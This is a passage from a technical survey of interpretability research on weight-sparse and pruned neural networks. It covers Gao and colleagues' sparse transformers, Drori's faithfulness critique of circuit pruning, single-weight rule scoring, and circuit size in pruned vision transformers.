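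Training therefore approached the theoretical rate for the curved edge only when it started with too many connections and pruned them afterwards. The test was small, with two simple images and an arrangement taken from the theory. But the subnetworks that remained after pruning resembled shearlets of different sizes and orientations. The largest reproduced the smooth parts of the image, and the smallest reproduced the jump at the edge.

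## Circuits in language models trained with few non-zero weights

Approximation theory counts how many non-zero weights a function needs, but not how easily a person can follow what those weights compute. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in November 2025 by training transformers with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights non-zero on Python code. They expected neurons with few connections to be easier to understand. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes weight-sparse training as interpretability by design, because it changes how the model is trained instead of analysing an ordinary model afterwards.

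### Training with almost all weights at zero

Larger OpenAI models generated the training data, 35 billion tokens of Python, of which 10 billion were deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the sparse models have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels.

After each step of Adam, the training procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, leaving the same fraction of non-zero weights in every matrix. Training starts with a dense model, and the number of non-zero weights falls steadily over the first half of the run. Each neuron keeps at least four non-zero weights, which makes it less likely to stop responding. The learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, so reducing the number of non-zero weights to a hundredth makes the learning rate ten times as large.

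Gao and colleagues also tried the random gates of Louizos, Welling and Kingma on a small language task. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

One component stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary. It adds a fixed score to each possible next token based on the current one. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow each other. But it has about 4.2 million entries. A model of this size with standard proportions has about 400 million other weights, so if only 1 in 1,000 of them were non-zero, the table would hold about ten times as many numbers as the rest of the network.

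The zero weights also tie the model to particular residual channels, because rotating the residual stream would make these weights non-zero. It therefore makes sense to ask what each channel represents.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string. Others require the word `in` after the variable of a `for` loop, or the right number of closing brackets at the end of a list.

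For each task, they look for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that can do it. A node is a single neuron, a single coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or the point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

The search trains a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1 for every node. If $\tau_i$ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the method mean-ablates it, using its average over the training text. The same choice applies to every prompt and every token position. Training lowers

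$$\text{task loss} + c \times (\text{number of nodes kept}),$$

where $c$ sets the price of a node. Like the L0 norm, the switch at $\tau_i = 0$ has no useful slope, so the method borrows the slope of a sigmoid when it computes gradients. For example, a node with $\tau_i = -0.2$ is out of the circuit, but the sigmoid has a slope of about 0.25 there, so gradient descent can still bring the node back.

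Finally, the method adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. It also rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores, though Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is principled. Because the results depend heavily on the settings, they ran the pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task.

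Their main measure of interpretability is the geometric mean of the number of edges over the 20 tasks, where fewer is better.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python about equally well. At any given task loss, the circuits from the sparse model were about 16 times smaller.

Part of this difference may come from counting edges rather than nodes. In a dense model, every node in one layer has a non-zero weight to every node in the next, so ten nodes connected to ten others have 100 edges. In a sparse model, the same 20 nodes may have only a handful. The factor of 16 therefore combines any reduction in the number of nodes with a reduction in connections per node. Both make a circuit easier to draw, but only a reduction in nodes means that fewer components are involved in the task.

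When the total number of weights, including zeros, was fixed, lowering the L0 norm made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the L0 norm fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Doubling the width this way quadruples the total number of weights and doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has half as many non-zero weights on average. Training for longer also improved the predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

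Circuit size is also only one measure of interpretability, and sparsity seemed to worsen another. Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit still worked if every node could take only two values, since an on-off signal is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. The results were noisy, but wider models tended to pass this test more easily, and at a given width, models with more non-zero weights did better.

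The circuits are sufficient by construction, because the search keeps only those that do the task when everything else is held at its average. To check whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues removed only a circuit's nodes from the full model. The model then did much worse on the task, even though these nodes are a tiny fraction of it.

### How one model closes a string

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues examined three by hand, spending about a day on each. They picked tasks whose circuits looked simple.

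The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and they can draw all of it. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the parts are five residual channels, two neurons and two attention channels. The circuit works as follows:

1. The code contains an opening token, either `("` or `('`. The two tokens write to different residual channels.
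2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token in the string looks for a high key, finds the opening quote, and copies its type.
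4. A positive result raises the score of the double closing quote, and a negative result raises that of the single one.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the circuit needs two neurons. Suppose the detector gives the opening quote an attention score of 8 and the 20 other tokens get 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the quote gets 2,981/3,001, or about 99%, of the attention. The last token then receives about +0.99 if the quote's type is +1 and about −0.99 if it is −1. If the head also used the type as its key, a single quotation mark (type −1) would score −8 and the head would ignore it.

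Gao and colleagues also tested the explanation outside the task. It implies that the last token's query should be constant. Fixing the query at a constant on all kinds of Python code raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the head's output. A constant query therefore preserves most of what the head does, but not all of it. Throughout the training data, one node near the end of the circuit is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this node as a good example, and that other nodes have less consistent meanings.

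The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think that with so few edges to check, a person might be able to find the circuit by following them, without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

Closing a list is harder because the model has to detect whether the list is inside another list. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one closing bracket, and the last row of a nested list such as `[[1, 2` needs two.

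In the circuit Gao and colleagues found, the token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 sums these in a single value channel, which is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to all earlier tokens and averages this channel over them. It writes the average to one residual channel, which represents the nesting depth of the list. A head in layer 4 converts the depth into a yes-or-no signal. This head attends to a sink (an option to attend to nothing) unless the depth is high enough, in which case it raises the score of the double bracket.

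The average depends on the length of the code as well as the number of opening brackets, so the circuit can misjudge nesting. In 20 tokens of code, two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.075 separates nested lists from flat ones. But if a nested list runs to 100 tokens, its two opening brackets give an average of only 0.02, and the circuit misclassifies it as flat. A comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list should raise the average and make the circuit misclassify the list as nested.

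Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input on the unpruned model, and it made both mistakes. On long nested lists, the errors tracked the falling value of the depth channel. These results are stronger evidence than the ablation tests, because the circuit predicted the whole model's behavior on inputs that were not used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also failed in this way. They may average brackets too, though a model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

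The drawing of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It omits 283 edges between the circuit's main channels and the rest of the network, as well as 11 other attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. To simplify the circuit, Gao and colleagues removed a layer-3 contribution that seemed to repeat the layer-2 count, and scaled up the layer-2 count to compensate. They tested this by replacing the layer-3 contribution with a multiple of the layer-2 count plus a constant. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting the contribution, so the contribution was largely but not entirely redundant.

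The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. Where the code defines the variable, one head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again later, another head matches it to the stored copy and copies the type from that token. Gao and colleagues describe this explanation as partial.

### Bridges to a dense model

All these circuits come from sparse models that nobody would otherwise use. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder, which maps in the other direction.

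Besides the usual loss on text, training penalises three kinds of mismatch:

- The encoder's translation of the dense stream differs from the actual sparse stream, or the decoder's translation of the sparse stream differs from the dense one.
- The dense model runs up to some layer, the encoder translates, and the sparse model finishes the computation with predictions unlike the dense model's.
- The sparse model runs first, the decoder translates, and the dense model finishes with predictions unlike its own usual ones.

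Ideally, any mixture of sparse and dense layers would give the same predictions. A model with four attention layers and four MLPs has $2^8 = 256$ such mixtures, so Gao and colleagues train only on those that switch between sparse and dense layers once.

This part of their work comes closest to searching for a sparse equivalent of a given network. The result is at best approximately equivalent, because the penalties make the two models' predictions similar only on average over the training text. Yan and colleagues approach the same problem by factorising the dense model's own matrices.

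To test a bridge, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change. Suppose the channel has activation $a$ on a string that began with a double quote, and would have $a'$ if the string had begun with a single one. They add

$$\alpha\,(a' - a)\,r$$

to the dense model's activations, where $r$ is the bridge's row of weights for that channel and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change). As $\alpha$ grew, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second channel tracked whether the current line should end in a colon, as it does after `while True` but not after `return True`. Changing it had the expected effect on the dense model too, but a weaker one.

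The channels therefore correspond to directions in the dense model that affect its behaviour in the expected way, but this does not show that the dense model computes the quote type with the same few connections. Gao and colleagues picked both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

### The cost of sparse training

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because hardware wastes computation on zeros. Gao and colleagues also found that many neurons die during training and contribute nothing afterwards, and they suspect that keeping only the largest weights is an inefficient way to explore different arrangements of connections. Better training methods could reduce the extra computation caused by these two problems.

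They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Even the largest of these models are far smaller than current language models, and more complex behaviour probably needs larger circuits. In a comment on a short summary of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would handle the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

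To get around the inefficiency of training sparse models, OpenAI suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones. A bridged model could also cover one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, rather than everything a dense model does. In their summary, Gao and colleagues say they mainly aim to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They hope it would reveal patterns to look for in larger models.

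### Repeating the experiment on stories

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the same project, presents the work as progress towards circuits that are both simpler and rigorously faithful. Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* and questioned whether the circuits are faithful.

Drori trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. Three were sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights non-zero, and one was dense. They had between 0.5 and 1.4 million non-zero weights each. There were three tasks:

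- Choose the pronoun that matches a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
- Choose the pronoun for the first of two people, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him".
- End a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models does not come only from counting edges.

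The circuits also looked interpretable, and Drori could explain how one from each task worked. But the explanations describe the pruned network, which may not work like the original. Drori used zero ablation instead of mean ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits.

### Circuits that were not there before

A pruning method that keeps 30 of 20,000 nodes can choose them in more than $10^{96}$ ways. With that much choice, it might assemble a circuit that does a task the original network never did. Drori points to earlier work in which choosing a mask was enough to get good performance on vision tasks from networks with random weights.

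To test this, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence about a man or boy, and "when" after one about a woman or girl. For example, "when rita went to the woods," should be followed by "when". Ordinary stories wouldn't teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, and Drori finds this difference somewhat reassuring. But finding a few dozen nodes that do a task well isn't enough to show that the original model did the task that way, or that it did the task at all.

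Circuits for real tasks could also be misleading. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the original model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the person's name. The pruned circuit keeps none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out how the original model finds the name.

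The tests of sufficiency and necessity would probably not reveal that this essential step is missing. The circuit is sufficient because it does the task alone. It would probably pass the test of necessity too, since its nodes carry the name's gender and the original model would do worse at the task without them.

Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. In one circuit for sentence endings, an output of the second MLP layer distinguishes questions from statements and helps choose the punctuation. In the original model, the same output does not distinguish them at the end of a sentence. In a circuit for the task with two people, one node is positive on male names before pruning but negative on female names afterward. Someone who studied only the pruned circuits would misinterpret what both nodes do in the original model.

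### The right answers for the wrong reason

Drori's last test used slightly different prompts. In the task with two people, the pronoun refers to the first person, but pruning used only prompts in which the two people had different genders. On those prompts, choosing the pronoun that matches the first person gives the same answer as choosing the one that does not match the second. The rules differ when both people have the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

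The unpruned model with 3,072 channels was right on 89% of prompts with different genders and 81% of prompts with the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning method 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs followed the second rule, so they gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when the genders were the same.

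The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, so chance determined which rule a circuit followed. Someone who ran the method only once could not tell from the loss which rule the circuit used. Testing on prompts where the possible rules give different answers would catch this mistake, but only if the tester had already thought of the alternative rule.

### How normalisation amplifies a few nodes

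Drori suggests one way for a very small circuit to reach a low loss. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation step before the final predictions divides by a smaller number and magnifies whatever is left.

For example, suppose ten nodes each add 0.3 in the direction that favours the correct answer, making 3 in total, while the rest of the model adds 4 at right angles to it. The stream has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so after normalisation its component in the direction of the correct answer is 3/5 = 0.6. If only two of the ten nodes are kept and everything else is set to zero, the stream has length 0.6, all in that direction. Normalisation scales this up to 1, so the two nodes alone have more effect than all ten had in the original model.

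One can prevent this by freezing the scale, which means running the original model first and dividing by its scale in the pruned model. In the example, the two nodes would then contribute 0.6/5 = 0.12. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses a similar rule on an image model, dividing by the larger of the original and current scales.

When Drori froze the scale, the circuits needed for a given loss became much larger, as one would expect if amplification had been helping smaller circuits reach that loss. But freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On the prompts with two people of the same gender, they did better in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the one with 1,024. Drori had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so the difference between the models may partly reflect luck in the tuning.

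Gao and colleagues' models also normalise the stream, so amplification could affect their circuits. Mean ablation keeps the removed nodes' average outputs, so the stream may shrink less.

### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

One commenter on Drori's post suspected that, more generally, a method that removes everything outside the circuit at once can leave out nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose node A adds 1 to the score for "her", B subtracts 6 and C adds 6, for a total of 1. Removing B and C together leaves the score at 1, so A seems to account for all of it. But removing C alone lowers the score to −5. A test that always removes both can't detect that C is essential while B is present.

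The commenter proposed removing only some of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary that tries to maximize the loss. In the example, the adversary would remove C and leave B. The circuit has to include C as well as A to keep the score positive whatever the adversary does.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this idea to a dense four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They use VPD, the method that Yan and colleagues compared with their sparse factors. Each part into which it splits a weight matrix reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. Every part outside the circuit has a multiplier $m_i$ between 0 (removed) and 1 (untouched). Complete ablation sets all of these to 0, and stochastic ablation draws them at random. Adversarial ablation looks for

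$$\max_{m}\ \text{loss}(m), \qquad 0 \le m_i \le 1,$$

by adjusting the multipliers with gradient ascent.

They tried all three on the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. These are the probabilities from two circuits, which they found by different kinds of pruning:

| Circuit | Complete ablation | Stochastic ablation | Adversarial ablation |
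|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts, pruned with complete ablation | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts, pruned with stochastic and adversarial ablation | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is easy to interpret. Some of its parts carry to the next word the information that a princess is female, and the others detect the verb and raise the score of a pronoun. These parts also influence "her" most strongly in the large circuit, so they are probably a real part of the mechanism. But the small circuit does better than the full model, which is a reason for caution. It leaves out the parts that suppress competing predictions, and the adversary can bring those predictions back.

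Pruning with stochastic ablation alone was not strict enough in this case. It gave Bushnaq and colleagues a circuit of 14 parts, which also fell below 0.0005 against an adversary. They expect the same problem in any circuit found by masking nodes without an adversary, which would include those of Gao and colleagues and of Drori.

An adversary can also be too strict. A network has thousands of parts that each affect a given output very slightly, and a strong enough adversary can combine these effects to break even a good explanation. When Bushnaq and colleagues attacked their decomposition of the whole model, 20 steps of gradient ascent changed the predictions moderately, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. They have no settled rule for how much resistance to require, but suggest basing it on the changes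 people would want to make to a model. The commenter mentioned one practical way to limit the adversary, which is to make it use the same choice of nodes for a whole batch of inputs so that it cannot exploit the quirks of each one.

Another commenter asked whether Drori's worry was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, since finding a useful subnetwork by luck would not make every circuit meaningless. The reply was that lottery tickets still need training, while the random networks Drori cited worked without training. The commenter accepted this.

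### Whether the fault lies in the training or the pruning

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself. Training and pruning are separate steps, so a sparse network might have clear mechanisms that this kind of pruning fails to find.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the original circuits. Drori's models were smaller and trained on prose, and zero ablation may have made the problem worse. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. A commenter reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Besides pruning, Gao and colleagues checked their explanations by changing individual activations, and the bracket circuit predicted mistakes that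 the unpruned model made.

But Gao and colleagues do not claim that their circuits are fully faithful. They would like the circuits to pass causal scrubbing, a test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It requires that one can replace an irrelevant node's activation with its value on any other text, not just with its average (mean ablation), and that two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. In early experiments, they found the first requirement alone much harder to meet than mean ablation. They met the second on some tasks but not on others.

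The comparison between sparse and dense models depends on the same pruning method. Drori therefore suggests choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Circuits from both kinds of model would probably grow, but not necessarily by the same factor. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids circuit extraction and tests explanations of single weights instead.

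## Tests on single weights and on pruned image models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's 2026 study of individual parameters avoids the risks of circuit extraction by keeping the rest of the network running. They switch off one weight and have a language model write a rule for when its removal matters.

### Scoring a rule for one weight

The test first runs the network on a large sample of text with and without the weight, and finds the positions where removing the weight changes the predictions most. The test gives these positions to the language model, which writes 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short Python function that takes a token and up to eight tokens on either side, and returns true or false.

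Let $L$ be the network's usual loss and $L_{\text{off}}$ its loss with the weight switched off everywhere. Each rule gives two more losses: $L_{\text{true}}$, with the weight on only where the rule is true, and $L_{\text{false}}$, with it on only where the rule is false. From these come two scores:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{true}} - L}{L_{\text{off}} - L}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{false}} - L}{L_{\text{off}} - L}.$$

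A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. For example, suppose switching the weight off raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0004. A loss of 2.00005 with the weight on only where the rule is true then gives a recovery of 0.875, and a loss of 2.00038 with the weight on only where the rule is false gives an inverse of 0.05.

The overall score, 0.875 here, is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. Without that limit, a rule that was true almost everywhere would score well for any weight. A random rule that is true at 40% of positions recovers about 40% of the effect and scores about 0.4, so the limit keeps random rules at or below 0.5.

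One weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model matters only when the current token is `import` or `from`. This rule has 100% recovery and 0% inverse.

### How many weights pass

The best of 100 rules may fit its text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim score it again on text the language model never saw. They do this on ten separate samples. A weight is robustly interpretable only if its score passes the threshold and is also confidently above what a weight with no valid rule would get. These are the results for four transformers, including the pair from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* and Pythia-70m, a small public language model:

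| Model | Training text | Weights | Robustly interpretable share of non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Python code | sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | simple stories | sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | simple stories | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | general text | dense | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Their non-zero weight counts differ by less than a factor of three, so the sparse model has both a higher proportion and a higher number of interpretable weights.

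The study's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31%. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates from a single check on unseen text, 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Requiring a score to hold up across samples removes roughly half of the sparse models' interpretable weights and most of the dense models'. The newer abstract does not define its criterion, which is presumably looser because the range lies above the robust rates.

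In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persists across repeated samples of text, compared with 47% in Pythia. A weight in Pythia can therefore look interpretable on one sample and not on the next.

Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more rules. The ranking of the four transformers stayed the same, so it is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

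### The weights without a rule

Even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights have no robust rule. Some of them probably have a role that the rules can't express. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark inside an open string. The best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. Such a rule would still fail for a weight that depends on something 50 tokens earlier, or on whether a phrase refers to a person.

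Other weights have effects too small to measure. Switching off a single weight changes the loss by between about 0.001 nats and less than a millionth of a nat, and rounding errors are larger than the smallest changes. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech and has 86 non-zero input weights. The strongest 20 include some that raise its activation on "said" and "whispered" and others that lower it on "thought" and "believed". The remaining 66 had effects smaller than the noise.

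Some of these weak weights may have no role. Anthropic's online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses the term "interference weights" for connections between interpretable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In a toy model, a connection's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit that training was meant to produce. This result fits the finding that high-impact weights more often have a rule, but the test cannot distinguish a useless weight from one whose role is too complicated to write down.

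The results therefore don't yet let anyone interpret a network one weight at a time. If the interpretable 15% were scattered at random, only about 1 in 44 two-weight paths through a neuron would have a rule for both weights. The true share may be higher, since important weights are interpretable more often. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation. The count is correct, but it is weak evidence that anyone understands the model. If 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, 99.9% of the parameters have an explanation even if nobody understands any of the non-zero weights.

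### Units in pruned image classifiers

Research on sparsity and interpretability began with image classifiers, where the results are less encouraging. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50 with a version of the lottery ticket method, removing a fifth of the remaining weights at a time. They counted how many of 2,048 units recognised a concept, such as a texture or an object. A unit qualified if the image regions where it was most active overlapped enough with regions labelled with that concept.

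The number of units that recognised a concept barely changed until fewer than 16.8% of the weights remained, and then it fell along with accuracy. Pruning could therefore remove five sixths of the weights without making the units easier or harder to interpret. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the units that had recognised a concept still recognised one, and about 70% of those recognised the same concept as before.

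von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, got a similar result for another classifier, GoogLeNet. Their automatic score measures how much the images that strongly activate a unit resemble each other. Its correlation with the fraction of weights removed was only 0.092. But networks that classified almost at random also scored well, since a unit that responds to one colour is easy to describe even if it helps with nothing. A score like this says little about whether anyone can follow the network's decisions.

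### Modular weights

Pruning does change how the weights are organised. One can treat a network as a graph, with units as points and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the links, and divide it into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$. The normalised cut adds up the share of each group's link strength that leaves the group:

$$\text{cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \text{rest})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

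Here $W$ is the total strength of the links from the group to the rest of the network, and $\text{vol}$ is the total link strength of the units in the group. A low cut means the network divides cleanly into modules. With 12 equal groups and evenly spread links, 11/12 of each group's link strength goes to other groups, so the cut is 11.

Sparse graphs are easier to divide, so researchers compare each network with copies that have randomly shuffled weights. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), pruned networks often had a lower cut than all 320 shuffled copies, though they were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues found that pruning to 90% sparsity often left multilayer perceptrons more modular than their shuffled copies, but did not have this effect in small convolutional networks.

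In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang applied this measure to DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The modularity gap is the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network. The gap was 0.27 for the dense model, 0.54 after Wanda removed 70% of the weights, and 1.03 after it removed 90%. When the shuffling kept the zeros in place and moved only the surviving weights, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33, so most of the increase came from the positions of the zeros.

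### Class circuits in a pruned vision transformer

Modular weights would be useful if they led to simpler decisions. To test whether they do, Zhang built IMPACT, an evaluation that compares models by their weights, single neurons, learned features, circuits, and maps of the pixels behind a decision. The most detailed part searches for a circuit for each of 100 classes, meaning a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's own decision about whether an image belongs to the class when all other nodes are held at their average.

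Three precautions make the comparison fairer. The first is to include a dense model that has had the same extra training as the pruned ones. Pruned models need this training to recover their accuracy, and it changes a model even without pruning. For example, one score measures how well the neurons most relevant to a class distinguish it from the others. The score was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 in the dense model with extra training, and 0.791 in the model pruned to 70%. The extra training caused the loss, and pruning undid a little of it.

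The second precaution is the limit on normalisation from the previous section, which stops it from amplifying the nodes that remain.

The third is to compare circuits that match their models equally well. Zhang measures the match with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

If a model assigns 20 of 100 images to a class, a circuit that never chooses the class agrees with the model on the other 80, but its kappa is 0. For each class, Zhang trimmed the circuits of all the models to the same kappa, 0.69 on average.

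The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average. The pruned models' circuits were slightly larger. The table includes models that recovered by training on the correct labels and others that recovered by imitating the dense model's predictions (distillation):

| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit size compared with dense (percentage points of all nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 0 |
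| Dense, fine-tuned | 0.27 | +0.24 |
| 70% pruned, labels | 0.54 | +0.75 |
| 70% pruned, distillation | 0.55 | +0.57 |
| 90% pruned, labels | 1.03 | +0.72 |
| 90% pruned, distillation | 1.03 | +0.84 |

The fine-tuned control comes from a separate comparison at a slightly higher kappa, 0.74. In that comparison, the model pruned to 70% needed 0.58 points more than the control, so the extra training explains only part of the increase.

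The increase is small, about 420 to 620 nodes on top of 11,100, and the pruned model's circuit was smaller in roughly a third of the classes. More important, there was no sign of a reduction large enough to make the circuits readable. With about 11,000 nodes, they are too large for a person to draw, unlike the 12-node circuit that closes a string.

The circuits contain the weights each class depends on. Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% without retraining, then restored some of the deleted weights. Restoring the weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, summed over the classes, although they were only 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning, and restoring the weights in that class's circuit brought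 it back to 92%.

### How firm the size result is

The size comparison holds only with the limit on amplification. When Zhang ran the same circuits without the limit, the dense model's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.63, while the kappa of the model pruned to 90% and distilled fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. In a comparison on 20 classes without the limit, the distilled models' circuits were 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller than the dense model's, though both differences could be due to chance. These circuits had been trained with the limit, so the check does not show how large circuits trained without it would be.

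Pruned models are also more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, models pruned to 70% sparsity kept about half, and models pruned to 90% kept almost none. A fragile model may need a larger circuit just to stay accurate under ablation. Zhang therefore tried replacing removed nodes with their values on other images. At 70% sparsity with distillation, the circuits were still 1.09 points larger than the dense model's. At 90%, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

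The result carried over to an older vision transformer, DeiT-B. Across 20 classes, circuits in the model pruned to 70% and retrained on labels were 1.57 points larger than those in the dense model. None of the alternative settings Zhang tried produced clearly smaller circuits.

### Why the language models came out differently

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. The vision experiments differ from these in several ways, so no single comparison can show why the results differ.

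The simplest difference between the studies is that Gao and colleagues count edges, while Zhang counts nodes. Zhang also counted weights, and found that the pruned circuits had about 3 times fewer than the dense ones at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%. But deleting weights evenly throughout a model would reduce the number in any fixed set of nodes by factors of 3.3 and 10, so the pruned circuits held a slightly larger share of the surviving weights than the dense ones did. Counting edges can therefore produce an apparent gain by itself. It does not explain everything, because Drori's sparse language models had smaller circuits even when measured in nodes. But that comparison did not limit amplification, and nobody has repeated it with Zhang's limit.

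Zhang's preferred explanation is that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning deletes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. No one has tested this directly, which would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. Two results on language models suggest that sparsity can still help when it comes later:

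- Yan and colleagues compared the circuits of their factorised and fine-tuned GPT-2 with those of a model trained sparse from the start, at the same number of non-zero weights. The two needed broadly similar numbers of edges on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly hurt its performance, while the factorised model's circuits passed this test on all four.
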